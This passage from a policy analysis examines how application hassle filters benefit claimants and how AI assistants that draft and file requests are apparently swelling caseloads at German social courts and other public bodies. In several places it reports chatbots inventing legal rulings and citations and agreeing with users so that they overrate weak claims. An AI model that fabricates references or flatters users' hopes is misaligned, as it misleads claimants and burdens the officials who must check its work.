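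The mix of recipients hardly changed. Parents and childless adults dropped out at similar rates, as did young people with and without a high school diploma. The remaining recipients stayed on benefits for as many months a year as before, so those who left had probably needed help for about as long. The number of recipients fell by 11.7 percent among people without a recent mental health diagnosis and by 6 percent among those with one, which suggests that some of those who left were better able to work. It also fell by 11.7 percent among people who had never claimed before, but by only 5 percent among those who had. Experience of the system seems to have helped people manage without an office.

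The same percentage fall in benefit receipt can still harm one group more than another. About 22 percent of young adults without a diploma received benefits in a given year, compared with 3 percent of those with one. An equal percentage fall therefore meant that the share of people who lost benefits was about seven times as large in the less educated group.

Distance mattered more in British Columbia than in the American study, perhaps because the province required applicants to deliver some documents in person and usually interviewed them face to face. Numbers fell by 13.8 percent where the closing added most to the distance to the nearest office, and by 6.2 percent elsewhere. Hicks also notes that local charities, librarians and the staff of politicians' offices seem to have stepped in to help. Without this help, the closings might have done more damage and perhaps harmed targeting more.

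Office closures led to a similar loss of food stamp recipients, but this loss was concentrated in cities. Bitler, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *The Intersection of Place and Need*, used records from one US state and found that participation fell by 7 to 9 percent in the two years after a nearby office closed. Since the next office is usually closer in a city, distance alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

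### What happens when somebody helps with the form

Researchers have also reduced hassle deliberately. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo studied 30,000 older Americans who probably qualified for food stamps but did not receive them. One group heard nothing, another was told that they probably qualified, and a third group was told the same and offered help applying. Staff at Benefits Data Trust, which provided the help, went through the application with people over the phone, according to its report *SNAP Take-up and Targeting*.

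Finkelstein and Notowidigdo found that 6 percent of the first group enrolled over the next nine months, compared with 11 percent of those who received only information and 18 percent of those who were also offered help. Telling people about the benefit added 5 percentage points, and offering help with the form added another 7. What Works Growth's *Toolkit Evidence on Interventions to Increase Take Up* puts the cost at $20 per person enrolled with information alone and $60 with help, while Benefits Data Trust reports that the new recipients qualified for an average of $1,300 a year.

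The newcomers were less needy than the people who enrolled without prompting, with smaller benefits and better health. By this measure, the original hassle had sorted people fairly well, and removing some of it made targeting worse. Hicks summarises a similar result from France. In an experiment by Castell and colleagues, help from a social worker raised take-up by 31 percent, with the largest increase among people entitled to only small amounts.

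But such results are weak evidence about the people who still do not apply. In the food stamp experiment, 82 percent of those offered help did not enrol. Some may not have qualified for food stamps or wanted them, but others may have been too ill, confused or suspicious to respond. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo think their results fit a situation in which needier people face greater obstacles. In that case, a little help brings in people who could almost have applied alone, and targeting looks worse because the neediest still do not apply. Even the less needy newcomers probably qualified, so worse targeting here means only that they needed the money less than existing recipients did.

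Other studies suggest that help with a form can work where information alone does not. Deshpande and Li describe an American experiment in which giving families both information and help with the application for college financial aid raised the share of students who finished college by 8 percentage points, or 29 percent. Information alone had no effect. Alatas and colleagues cite an experiment with the Earned Income Tax Credit in which the complexity of the form significantly affected whether people claimed the credit.

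Moving forms online has had less consistent effects. *The Effect of Lower Transaction Costs on Social Security Disability Insurance Application* (Foote, Grosz and Rennane, 2018) studied a simpler online application that the US government introduced in 2009. Hicks reports that the online application increased both the number of people who applied and the number who received benefits. But research cited by Deshpande and Li found that electronic filing had only a moderate effect on claims for the tax credit, and that online claims had no effect on the take-up of unemployment insurance.

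### Waiting, small steps and renewals

Waiting for a decision takes no skill at paperwork, so it may sort people better than filling in forms does. Alatas and colleagues cite a 1991 study of disability insurance by Parsons, which found that longer delays led to a group of applicants who were more likely to die in the following years, apparently because the delays discouraged healthier people. This improved targeting, but it also meant that very sick people waited longer for money.

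A single extra step can deter many people from enrolling. Massachusetts used to enrol people automatically in free health insurance if they qualified but had not chosen a plan. The economists Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner found that enrolment fell by about a third when the state stopped doing this. The people who dropped out tended to be young and healthy, but also poor. This might count as good targeting if the aim is to reach the sick, but healthy people cost an insurer little, so keeping them out reduces spending by a smaller share than it reduces enrolment.

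Renewals put people through the hassle again after they have already qualified. Some have since found work and no longer need the benefit, but others miss a deadline, as many families did when Tennessee sent out its 49-page Medicaid form. Alatas and colleagues cite research showing that food stamp take-up was higher in states and years with longer gaps between renewals.

Indiana made both applying for benefits and renewing them harder when it replaced face-to-face help from caseworkers with phone and internet services. Wu and Meyer compared the effects on several benefits and, as Hicks reports, found the largest fall in cash welfare. They also found that the change kept out less needy people at application but pushed out needier ones at renewal. A study that only compared the average recipient before and after could have missed this, because the two effects partly cancel out. An office that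 wants to use hassle as a filter would do less harm by placing it at application than at renewal.

| Study | Type of hassle | Who dropped out or came in | Effect on targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and Li | Less help with forms, busier offices | Dropped out: people with moderately severe conditions, little schooling or low earnings | Worse |
| Alatas and colleagues | Having to travel, queue and apply | Dropped out: mostly better-off households | Better |
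| Alatas and colleagues | A longer journey to apply | Dropped out: rich and poor about equally | No clear change |
| Hicks | Less help in person, longer journeys | Dropped out: most groups, especially first-time claimants | Little change |
| Bitler and colleagues | Loss of a nearby office | Dropped out: mainly people in cities | Not clear |
| Finkelstein and Notowidigdo | Less hassle: information and help by phone | Came in: healthier people with smaller benefits | Worse, though newcomers probably qualified |
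| Castell and colleagues | Less hassle: help from a social worker | Came in: especially people owed small amounts | Worse |
| Shepard and Wagner | One extra step to enrol | Dropped out: younger, healthier and poorer people | Better by health, worse by income |
| Wu and Meyer | Phone and internet services instead of caseworkers | Dropped out: less needy people at application, needier ones at renewal | Better at application, worse at renewal |

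### How far the evidence applies to AI assistants

Human help with forms is the nearest precedent for an AI assistant that fills them in. On that evidence, assistants should raise take-up, and many of the new recipients will qualify but need the benefit less than existing recipients do. The people in greatest difficulty may still not apply. In the food stamp experiment, most people who probably qualified did not enrol even after being contacted and offered help. An assistant that waits for a user to ask could reach even fewer.

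The American office closings also give some reason to expect that more educated applicants will use AI assistants more. When in-person help disappeared, people who had finished high school were more likely to switch to the online form. If the same pattern holds for assistants, they may widen the gap between educated and less educated applicants, at least at first. But an assistant that explains a form in plain language, and doesn't require users to know which form they need, could be much easier to use than a government website. Studies of online forms cannot show which effect will be larger.

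Another limitation of the experiments with human help is that their organisers offered it to people who were likely to qualify, while an AI assistant will help almost anyone who asks. The food stamp results are therefore good evidence about eligible people who had not claimed, but they provide very little evidence of how many ineligible people would apply if it took them no effort.

The Indonesian study is more relevant to this second group, because it shows how much of the sorting depended on a cost of $1.70. If applying cost nothing, the break-even chance would be zero, and even a family with a 1 percent chance of passing the test would have reason to apply. The study's calculation for testing every household approximates this situation. Recipients would be somewhat better off than when people had to make the trip, but officials would have to run more than two and a half times as many tests,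 since only 38 percent of households had applied.

That calculation assumes that officials could do all those tests as carefully as before. None of these studies covered a case where nearly all of the hassle disappeared for everybody at once, so none measured what happens to an office when most potential applicants apply. When the American offices closed, neighbouring offices had a mild version of this problem. They only became busier, but awards to the people they served fell by 9 percent.

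## Which costs do AI assistants remove, and which do they leave?

An AI assistant makes some parts of an application almost effortless and hardly changes others. Schmitz and colleagues matched the learning, compliance and psychological costs of dealing with government to the AI capabilities that could lower each one. The table condenses their list and adds what the applicant still has to do.

| Type of cost | The task | What an assistant can do | What remains |
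|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Finding out that a benefit or right exists | Search for entitlements and alert the user | Giving the assistant enough personal information |
| Learning | Understanding the rules and judging whether one qualifies | Explain them plainly and compare them with the user's details | Making sure the advice is right |
| Compliance | Writing letters and filling in forms | Draft the text and complete the fields | Reading the result and taking responsibility for it |
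| Compliance | Using websites and collecting documents | Operate the browser, find files and attach them | Proving identity, and getting documents that do not exist yet |
| Compliance | Meeting deadlines and answering follow-up letters | Track dates, remind the user or reply | Deciding whether to go on |
| Psychological | Explaining the case again to each new official | Keep a full record of it | Interviews in person |
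| Psychological | Wondering about progress, chasing replies and dealing with refusals | Check the status, make the calls and report only what matters | Waiting, and living with the decision |

Their list does not include stigma, and an assistant does little for a shopper who is ashamed to pay with food stamps. Some people may still find it easier to ask a chatbot about money troubles than to ask an official.

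### What assistants could do by late 2026

Explaining and drafting are the most mature of these capabilities. Schmitz told a reporter that people once had to paste the background to a case into a chatbot piece by piece, but can now photograph a letter and get a fairly good reply in one go (Syzov, 2026, in the Ukrainian article *AI Agents Are Swamping Public Services with Requests*). Help is also available when offices are closed. *RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026) cites research showing that about half of Americans' conversations with Google's AI about government services take place outside working hours.

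Assistants can also act on websites. On 15 October 2026 OpenAI gave its ChatGPT extension for Chrome the ability to fill in forms, send messages and download files in a user's open tabs. The company's suggested requests include completing a new dentist's form, and filling in a registration form but stopping before submitting it (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*). *ChatGPT can now do more in Google Chrome* (Gangwar, 2026) explains that the assistant can take the answers from the user's past chats and connected apps. OpenAI offers the extension on every ChatGPT plan, but Rijo could not establish whether every plan includes control of tabs.

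AI has more trouble with government websites than with government rules. Jordan and colleagues at the World Bank asked four AI models about 20 public services in each of 166 countries. They also sent AI agents to find the official page for obtaining a birth certificate and go as far as the login. In every country, the models scored higher for describing services than the agents did for reaching one, and the average gap was 2.4 points out of 10. Some sites blocked automated visitors, and others relied on code that agents had trouble reading. The final agent tests ran in spring 2026, so newer models may do better. An assistant inside the user's browser also avoids part of the problem, because the user has often already found the page and signed in.

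The models gave specific, detailed answers for almost every country, but they were much worse at giving a working official link for poor countries than for rich ones. Jordan and colleagues graded whether answers cited official sources, not whether they were correct. There is little evidence on correctness. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (February 2026), the first benchmark of its kind, introduced 22,066 test questions about UK government services.

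### What still costs the applicant something

An assistant can't attend an interview or waive a fee. Many services also require applicants to prove who they are. Jordan and colleagues recommend that governments make their information pages easier for agents to use, but they don't extend this advice to logins, payments and identity checks, where friction often protects people from fraud.

Genuine evidence still takes work to obtain. An assistant can list the medical records that a disability claim needs, but a doctor still has to examine the patient. In *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation*, Buck (2026) warns that AI can produce long, authoritative-looking complaints with little evidence behind them. Buck runs a financial firm that receives complaints, but he is right to distinguish well-written claims from well-supported ones. Having to supply evidence remains a real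 obstacle only if the office can recognise a fake. Schmitz and colleagues found that some people in Brazil had tried to obtain disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates.

Assistants can also create new work for the people who use them. Mid Cheshire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust, in England, warns patients that AI may make a complaint too complicated or add irrelevant legal references, and that the trust may then take longer to review it or ask for a new version. Ombudsman WA, which handles complaints about public bodies in Western Australia, may ask people to rewrite an AI-generated complaint in their own words, and offers a prompt that produces a simpler one.

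Some of the legal references that chatbots supply are false. *UK Public Bodies Battle a Barrage of Chatbot-Generated Complaints* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a *Guardian* report, cites Deborah Evans, who heads an association of local government lawyers in Britain, as saying that chatbots cite Canadian cases to British councils and sometimes invent them. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* (2026) attributes part of the problem to users who treat the chatbot as an expert in everything. A user can produce a false citation in seconds, but council staff have to look it up. The consumer organisation Which? therefore advises people to learn their rights from a reliable source before asking a chatbot to draft anything. People who follow this advice still do much of the work of learning the rules themselves, while those who ignore it shift some of that work to the council.

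AI assistants still improve access despite these drawbacks. Ombudsman WA also tells public agencies that AI helps vulnerable people express their complaints, and that clearer complaints make the agency's job easier.

### How cheaper applications change who applies

Suppose a claim is worth £1,000, and the claimant would pay £100 to avoid the effort of filing it. The claim is then worth filing only if its chance of success is at least 10 percent. If an assistant reduces the effort to the equivalent of £2, that threshold falls to 0.2 percent.

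Reducing the effort of applying attracts two very different kinds of claimant. Suppose the award is £1,000 and an assistant cuts each claimant's effort by 98 percent. One claimant is a woman with a 60 percent chance of success, whose illness makes paperwork so exhausting that she would pay £700 to avoid it. She had given up because she needed a 70 percent chance to break even. With the assistant, she would pay only £14 to avoid the remaining effort, so she needs a 1.4 percent chance and files. The other is a healthy man with a 3 percent chance, which gives him an average gain of £30. He would not have applied when he valued the effort at £100, but now that it has fallen to £2, he files too.

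The assistant makes claims easier to file but doesn't reduce what the office spends on reading them. Her claim and his may look equally polished when they arrive. If the office spends £80 on reading each claim, it spends about £130 for each claim like hers that succeeds and about £2,700 for each claim like his that succeeds.

The costs that assistants don't remove now matter more. A non-refundable £50 fee would raise the chance of success an applicant needs to break even from 0.2 to 5.2 percent. That would deter the man, but the woman would still apply if she could afford it.

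In *The Coasean Singularity*, an economic analysis of AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe the same effect in markets generally. They expect agents to take on many tasks that people would never have attempted, because agents lower the threshold of "worth doing" and can keep trying after repeated failures.

Few people work out a break-even chance before they complain. Schmitz and colleagues accept this, but say the model often describes populations well even when it describes individuals badly. In any case, claimants act on the chance they think they have. People now challenge costly refusals more often in German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, because it is easy, but there is no evidence that they are more likely to win. An assistant can improve a claimant's real chances by finding relevant evidence, but it can also merely make the claimant more confident,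 and a man who believes that his 3 percent chance is 30 percent will pay the £50 fee. Syzov reports that this is why some business owners worry about chatbots' tendency to agree with users.

Other people had never considered making a claim. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, describes asking an AI agent whether his house was in a fair band for council tax, the UK's local property tax. It replied that his band was higher than all his neighbours' and suggested what it could do next. Loosemore stopped it there. He expects it would otherwise have compared floor areas, extensions and sale prices, then written and submitted an appeal, for "one click and about 12p".

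That is his forecast, not a test result, but the unprompted suggestion did happen. If a successful appeal saved £100 and filing cost 12p, an appeal would be worth filing with about a one in 800 chance of success. A low earner could learn from the same kind of suggestion that a tax credit exists, which would remove one of the most harmful learning costs.

### The worked example with cheaper applications

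In the earlier example, 100 needy people value a benefit at 100 each, 300 less needy people value it at 10, and serving anyone costs 50. If assistants cut all hassle by 90 percent, the burden of the forms falls from 11 to 1.1, so the less needy apply. Where the forms had imposed a burden of 120 on half of the needy, it falls to 12, so those 50 people apply too.

| | Office serves everyone who applies | Office checks each application at a cost of 5 and serves only the needy |
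|---|---|---|
| Same burden for everyone, no assistants | +3,900 | +3,400 |
| Same burden for everyone, hassle cut by 90% | −7,440 | +2,560 |
| Forms keep out half of the needy, no assistants | +1,950 | +1,700 |
| Forms kept out half of the needy, hassle cut by 90% | −7,985 | +2,015 |

If the office serves everyone who applies, it now reaches all the needy, but the result is very poor in both cases because the programme spends 15,000 on people who gain only 3,000.

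With checking, the result where the forms had kept out half of the needy is +2,015 even if all 400 people apply. That is slightly better than the +1,950 before, and the office now helps 100 needy people instead of 50. Where the forms had sorted people well, checking reduces the loss but can't restore the original +3,900 while everybody applies. Easier applications are therefore most valuable where the old hassle was a bad filter.

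The figure of +2,015 assumes that each check costs 5 and is never wrong. If each check cost 10, the result would be only +15. If checks still cost 5 but the official misjudged 1 percent of each group, the result would be +1,845, and at 12 percent the programme would do slightly more harm than good.

The accuracy of the check also affects who applies. A less needy person who spends 1.1 to apply for a benefit worth 10 breaks even at an 11 percent chance of approval. If such people know that the check wrongly passes fewer than 11 percent of them, they have no reason to apply. If all of them stayed away from a perfect check, the result would rise from +2,015 to +3,845, because the office would have 300 fewer applications to read. A careless check attracts more people who don't qualify, and the office must then rely on that same check to judge them.

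### When other rules depend on the hassle

Before assistants arrived, serving everyone was a sensible policy for the office. The forms kept the less needy away, so checks would only have reduced its result from +3,900 to +3,400. Assistants made the policy a poor one, though the office had changed nothing.

*Levels of Friction* (2025), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, ranks activities by how hard they are to do, from level 0, where something happens automatically, to level 6, where it is physically impossible. Level 1 activities are legal and easy, and level 2 activities are available but annoying. Mowshowitz thinks AI moves many activities from level 2 to level 1, or even close to level 0.

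Zvi considers friction bad by default and would gladly leave paperwork to AI. But some friction is "load bearing", because people have made other arrangements that depend on it. A shop can offer generous refunds with few questions because returns are a nuisance, so most people who bother have a real reason. If an assistant could request refunds for every purchase its user slightly regretted, the shop would have to become stricter with everyone.

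Zvi's larger example is lawsuits, which are slow and expensive to file. The legal system is built on that assumption. If filing became easy, people who could never have afforded to sue could credibly threaten to. Rarely enforced rules would begin to matter, including some that make little sense in practice. AI would also make lawsuits cheaper to defend against, but Zvi expects this to solve only part of the problem.

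Zvi allows that such changes may sometimes be good. Education might improve, for instance, where AI makes old kinds of homework pointless. But he argues that somebody has to adjust the arrangement, often by adding a different friction. He relies on examples and doesn't estimate how much friction an arrangement can lose before it fails.

In the worked example, a 10 percent cut in the burden is enough to stop it filtering applicants. Cutting it from 11 to 10.45 makes no difference to who applies, but at 9.9 all 300 less needy people apply. The result then falls to −10,960, which is worse than after a 90 percent cut, because applicants still bear most of the hassle and it no longer keeps anybody out. Real people differ more than the two groups in the example, so a real office would see a gradual change. Even so, an office could be worse off with hassle that is slightly too weak to sort people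 than with no hassle at all.

### Waiting

Assistants affect waiting differently, because a queue can grow in response. An assistant can stay on hold, check a case's status or look for a free appointment all day. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent uses computing power rather than human time, so it can begin a negotiation earlier and continue longer than a person would. For the same reason, it can join a queue earlier and stay in it longer.

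In the earlier example of a queue for 100 places, the less needy gave up once the burden of waiting passed 10. If each hour of waiting is a burden of 1, a wait of just over 10 hours deters them. If assistants reduce the burden of an hour to 0.1, deterring them takes a wait of just over 100 hours. A needy person with an assistant then bears a burden of about 10, as before, so the assistants save nobody any trouble. A needy person without one faces a burden of more than 100 and gives up.

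That calculation covers waiting that takes up a person's attention, but an assistant doesn't make the delay itself easier to bear. A patient who waits eight months for a hip operation is in pain for eight months, even if an assistant monitors the waiting list, and a family without money can't pay the rent while its claim is pending. An assistant may also lengthen such queues by making them easier to join.

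Cancelled appointments usually go to whoever asks first, so an applicant whose software checks every minute will beat one who checks at lunchtime. The advantage disappears once everybody has the software.

### Who has a good assistant?

Schmitz and colleagues note that anyone can get an AI model to write text for free, but that the most capable agents cost money. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether people have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. It describes one future in which wealthy people use premium agents to get better results from health care and the courts, and another in which publicly provided agents fill in forms and pursue entitlements for people on low incomes.

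Suppose that, in the worked example, everyone has an assistant except the 50 needy people who struggle with forms. Those 50 still don't apply, but the 300 less needy people do. The result is −9,885 if the office serves everyone and +365 if it checks applicants, compared with +1,950 before any assistants existed. Less needy applicants then outnumber needy ones six to one, and the programme helps no more needy people than it did originally.

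How much an assistant's quality matters probably depends on the service. If the law entitles everyone below a certain income to a fixed payment, a free assistant that completes the form correctly is as good as an expensive one. If applicants compete for limited places, or an official has discretion, a better assistant may win its user a benefit that would otherwise have gone to someone else. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that weaker AI agents predictably lose when they negotiate with stronger ones, which could matter to a patient whose insurer also uses AI. One proposed remedy is a basic service for everyone. Sharp and colleagues add that people with few alternatives are likely to depend more on their agents, so errors and breakdowns would hurt them more.

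Sharp and colleagues, however, expect technical skill to matter less as people become able to give instructions in ordinary language, and they point to ChatGPT's rapid growth in low- and middle-income countries.

### Firms that file for a share of the award

Some people never deal with an assistant because a company files for them. Claims management companies have long used templates to submit claims in bulk, such as those for delayed flights and personal injuries in the UK. Schmitz and colleagues report that the firm usually handles the bureaucracy and keeps part of whatever the client receives. Some companies now advertise that they use AI for this work.

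A firm of this kind can act as a filter by turning weak cases away. If it takes a quarter of a £1,000 award and spends £100 preparing each claim, it needs a 40 percent chance of success to break even. If preparation costs £2, the firm needs only a 0.8 percent chance, so it has much less reason to be selective. Clients pay nothing if the claim fails, so they have no reason to hold back either.

Mass claims can also harm clients who have a good case. A commentator quoted in Be Clever With Your Cash's *Chat GPT got me a new mattress* recalls that claims managers submitted thousands of complaints about payment protection insurance, which British banks had sold alongside loans. The complaints all followed the same pattern and none explained how the customer came to buy the insurance, so many people lost. The commentator expects the same result if everybody asks ChatGPT for a standard complaint,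 because companies will answer with standard letters.

A free assistant could still save people with good claims the £250 a firm would take, and competition from assistants might put some firms out of business. Governments can also limit the firms' income without making it harder for individuals to file. In the Netherlands, where a surge in objections to property valuations had strained the system, a reform stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on some types of request.

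## Are public services being flooded?

If easier applications bring in new applicants, some offices should already have noticed. Schmitz and colleagues looked for signs of this in 12 countries. They define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public service, caused by AI use, that substantially strains the service. An office can usually show that it is under strain, but it is much harder to show that AI is the cause, because demand also rises when living costs go up, rules change or officials make more mistakes.

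### How the researchers found 84 cases

The researchers chose countries that commonly report on their administration, including Estonia, South Korea, Brazil and the United States, and sorted services into 13 areas such as benefits, tax, courts and freedom of information. A language model with web search went through each area in each country and suggested a total of 2,288 services that AI use might be flooding. The model then gathered evidence on nearly all of them, and a separate sceptical review recommended which to keep. The first author made the final decision on each case.

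A service had to meet three criteria. First, AI had to be able to save people effort in a specific way, such as by drafting a complaint that they could then submit online. Second, there had to be evidence that demand had changed in the way one would expect if people were using AI like this, and a rise in requests was not enough by itself. Third, the public body or a reputable outside source, such as an established newspaper, had to have attributed the change to AI.

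Only 84 services in 11 jurisdictions passed, or about 4 percent. Officials blamed AI in 58 of these cases, and the evidence for the other 26 comes only from outside sources. Courts and legal services account for 19 cases, complaints to regulators for 10 and benefits for 9.

The 4 percent figure does not estimate how common flooding is. The criterion that excluded the most candidates was that somebody must have publicly blamed AI, and an office may be flooded without knowing why. The model also picked services that seemed likely to be affected, so the 2,288 candidates were not a random sample.

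### More requests and longer requests

Schmitz and colleagues found more requests in 50 cases (60 percent) and longer or more complex requests in 76 (90 percent). Forty-two cases had both, so only eight had more requests without an increase in length or complexity.

Longer requests can overwhelm an office even if no more people apply. One German social court received letters of more than 4,000 pages, and a limit on the number of letters per person would not have helped. In the worked example, doubling the cost of each check eliminated almost all of the gain from the programme.

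In 87 percent of the cases, people used AI to write text but found the right office and submitted the text themselves. The researchers saw no sign yet of agents operating government websites on a large scale. This may be because AI writing tools are more mature and easier to get than agents, and because officials can recognise AI writing. Ombudsman WA tells public agencies to look for very formal language, a rigid structure, repeated phrases and references to laws that do not clearly relate to the complaint. None of these signs appears in a form made up of tick boxes and short fields. If assistants fill in such forms, the office sees only that more are arriving and may attribute the increase to something else. The dataset probably misses these cases.

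### The German social courts

The best-documented case is Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, pensions, disability and health insurance. People who sue over their own benefits pay no court fees and do not need a lawyer, so the main obstacle was the work of writing to the court or finding somebody to do it.

Lawyers also acted as a filter. The Hessisches Landessozialgericht (2026), which hears appeals in the state of Hesse, explains in *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* that lawyers tell clients when a case is hopeless and keep their submissions short. But it adds that few lawyers will work for the low standard fees, and that people on basic benefits cannot agree to pay more. According to a parliamentary question in the Bundestag, there were 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law. Many people who now use a chatbot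 may therefore not have had access to a lawyer.

Citing the magazine *Legal Tribune Online*, Schmitz and colleagues write that some social courts largely attribute a 55 percent rise in caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. The judges' association NRV (2026) cites the same magazine but gives 55 percent as the rise in urgent applications in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state. An urgent application asks the court for a provisional order while the main lawsuit continues. The applicant must show that the claim is probably justified and that waiting would do serious harm.

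Official figures support the narrower reading. Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) gives figures for ordinary lawsuits in the state, and Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) covers one of the state's eight social courts. Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026) reports the results of a survey by a judges' journal. The most recent figures cover disputes with the jobcentres that pay basic income support. They come from three advocacy groups and appear in Sell's *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (2026).

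| Where and when | Change in ordinary lawsuits | Change in urgent applications |
|---|---|---|
| North Rhine-Westphalia, 2025 | +9% | +55% |
| Duisburg, 2025 | +10% | +53% |
| Judges' journal survey, 2025 | +10% | +47% |
| Jobcentre disputes nationwide, January to July 2026 | +19% | +125% |

Urgent applications made up only about a tenth of new cases at the Duisburg court, so its total caseload rose by just 13 percent. The increase was larger in Hesse, at almost 20 percent in 2025. Compared with the previous year, new cases there were down 1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, up 19 percent in the second, up 34 percent in the last, and up 46 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Reports from later in 2026 describe increases elsewhere. Urgent cases rose by almost 60 percent in Baden-Württemberg, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Justiz in BW* (2026), and more than doubled at a court in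 northern Germany, according to ntv's *KI-Anträge sorgen für Klagewelle am Sozialgericht* (2026).

### Why the courts are under strain with fewer cases than before

The surge started from a low base. The German welfare association VdK (2026) calculates that new social court cases nationwide fell by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024. Even after the increase, Duisburg's social court received 10,850 cases in 2025, compared with 13,343 in 2016. Urgent applications over basic income support there reached 728, compared with 1,273 in 2016, when applicants had no help from AI.

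Sozialgericht Duisburg also had fewer judges, with the equivalent of 29.4 full-time judges in 2025, down from 31.3 in 2024. New cases per judge therefore rose by 21 percent, from 306 to 369, although the number of new cases rose by only 13 percent. The 2025 figure was the highest since at least 2020. In Hesse, officials had been discussing job cuts because fewer people were going to court.

Longer submissions add to the workload. According to the Hessisches Landessozialgericht, judges must read and follow everything the parties send, including descriptions of events that never happened and incorrect references to rulings. When a court asks a question, it often gets another long AI-written text that answers only part of the question and contains new errors. The court complains that people trust the AI's legal opinion more than the court's explanations.

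So far, however, the courts have kept delays under control. The average lawsuit in Duisburg took 13.7 months in 2025, about a month less than in 2024, though the number of open cases grew by 4 percent. Courts in Hesse decided urgent cases slightly faster than the year before, but ordinary lawsuits took 20.7 months, up from 20. Judges have to deal with urgent applications first, so they risk falling behind on other cases.

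### Were the additional cases well founded?

Christine Fuchsloch, the president of Germany's Federal Social Court, has warned that urgent applications written with AI could block the courts. The headline of her interview with Rath (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, refers to AI-generated submissions "that lead nowhere". Results in Hesse seem at first to support her warning. When judges there ruled on urgent applications in 2025, applicants won completely in 10 percent of cases and partly in another 6 percent.

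But judges ruled on only about half of the urgent applications and 22 percent of the lawsuits. Many of the others ended when the authority conceded, the two sides settled or the claimant withdrew. In Duisburg, a third of all completed lawsuits succeeded at least partly. The advocacy groups that Sell cites report about the same share for lawsuits against jobcentres in 2025. They also found that errors or omissions by the jobcentre led to 51 percent of successful objections, the complaints that people make to the jobcentre before they can sue. Most lawsuits that ended in 2025 began before the surge, however, so these results are weak evidence about the newcomers.

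Urgent cases give quicker evidence, because courts usually decide them within two months. According to Medienservice Sachsen, the press service of the state of Saxony, the success rate in urgent cases there was 26.1 percent in 2024 and 24.4 percent in 2025. Suppose that urgent applications in Saxony rose by 47 percent, as in the judges' survey. For every 100 applications in 2024, there were then 147 in 2025, and the number of successes rose from about 26 to about 36. If the usual applicants did as well as before, about 10 of the 47 additional applications succeeded, or 21 percent.

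On those assumptions, the newcomers did somewhat worse than earlier applicants. About ten people got a provisional order that they would not otherwise have asked for, and the court handled 37 more applications that failed. The calculation depends on the borrowed 47 percent being accurate. The success rate had already fallen much further before the surge, from 37.3 percent in 2022, so something other than a sudden wave of AI-written applications was reducing it.

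### AI, hardship and harsher decisions

Sozialgericht Duisburg thinks AI played a major part in the rise in urgent applications, for several reasons. The rise began in the second half of 2025, many applications came from people without a lawyer, and the texts were often very long and cited rulings that did not exist. The rise also reached areas of law beyond basic benefits.

The court's report contains other explanations, though. Urgent applications over social assistance doubled in 2025. This area included many disputes over nursery assistants, most of them urgent, which arose because a regional authority had changed how it approved such help. The president of the Hessisches Landessozialgericht mentions the weak economy, rising living costs and welfare reforms before AI. The advocacy groups point to hardship and say that jobcentres have become harsher.

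A new law on basic income support took effect on 1 July 2026, too late to explain most of the increase between January and July, let alone the increase in 2025. Hardship is more difficult to rule out, because people who have run out of money would also file urgent applications rather than wait a year or more for a judgment.

In Hesse, cases over basic income support rose by 42 percent between 2024 and 2025, while cases over accident insurance did not rise. If easier writing alone had caused the surge, accident insurance cases should have increased too. But hardship alone would not explain the sudden change in the style and length of submissions. Most likely, more people had a reason to go to court just as writing to one became much easier. The available figures cannot show how many of them would have gone anyway.

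### Property taxes, planning and other tribunals

Schmitz and colleagues also count Dutch objections to property valuations among their more serious cases. Municipalities value homes for tax, and an owner who wanted to object had to know something about how valuations work or use a firm that did. The number and complexity of objections increased. But firms that collected a fee for objections had good reason to file as many as possible, with or without AI, so it is hard to say how much AI contributed. The researchers do not report how many of the additional objections succeeded. The Dutch research institute TNO still treated "service flooding" mainly as something to prepare for in *When AI floods government services* (2026), and wrote in May 2026 that requests could rise sharply.

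The British cases in the dataset include online claims for money and consultations on local plans, in which councils ask residents where new building should go. People used to need to know planning rules to write a detailed objection. A consultation has no winners or losers, so it has no success rate, but the council still has to work through the arguments. Computer Weekly reports that appeals against benefit decisions have also increased.

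Australia's workplace tribunal partly blames AI for a 70 percent increase in its workload over three years, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*. The article also describes a tenant in New Zealand who used AI to claim $40,000 over problems that included unsafe drinking water and a broken dryer. The New Zealand tribunal awarded $80. The tenant had a valid complaint, so the case would count as a success in a tally of cases won, even though the tribunal had to consider a claim 500 times the size of the award.

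Freedom of information requests raise a different problem, because people generally don't have to show that they need the information. The Australian government considered bringing back fees for these requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. Opposition politicians called the plan undemocratic. Governments do not always welcome these requests, so officials may have more than one reason to blame AI for the volume.

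### How strong is the evidence that AI is the cause?

Schmitz and colleagues defend their findings by arguing that any other explanation would have to assume that many officials and observers, in different countries and services, all wrongly blamed AI. This is a good argument that AI has made requests longer and more complicated, since officials can see invented rulings and 300-page complaints for themselves. It is a weaker argument that AI has increased the number of requests, because an official who receives more of them and recognises AI writing in many cannot tell whether those people would have written anyway. Officials in different countries also read similar news about AI, so their judgements are not fully independent.

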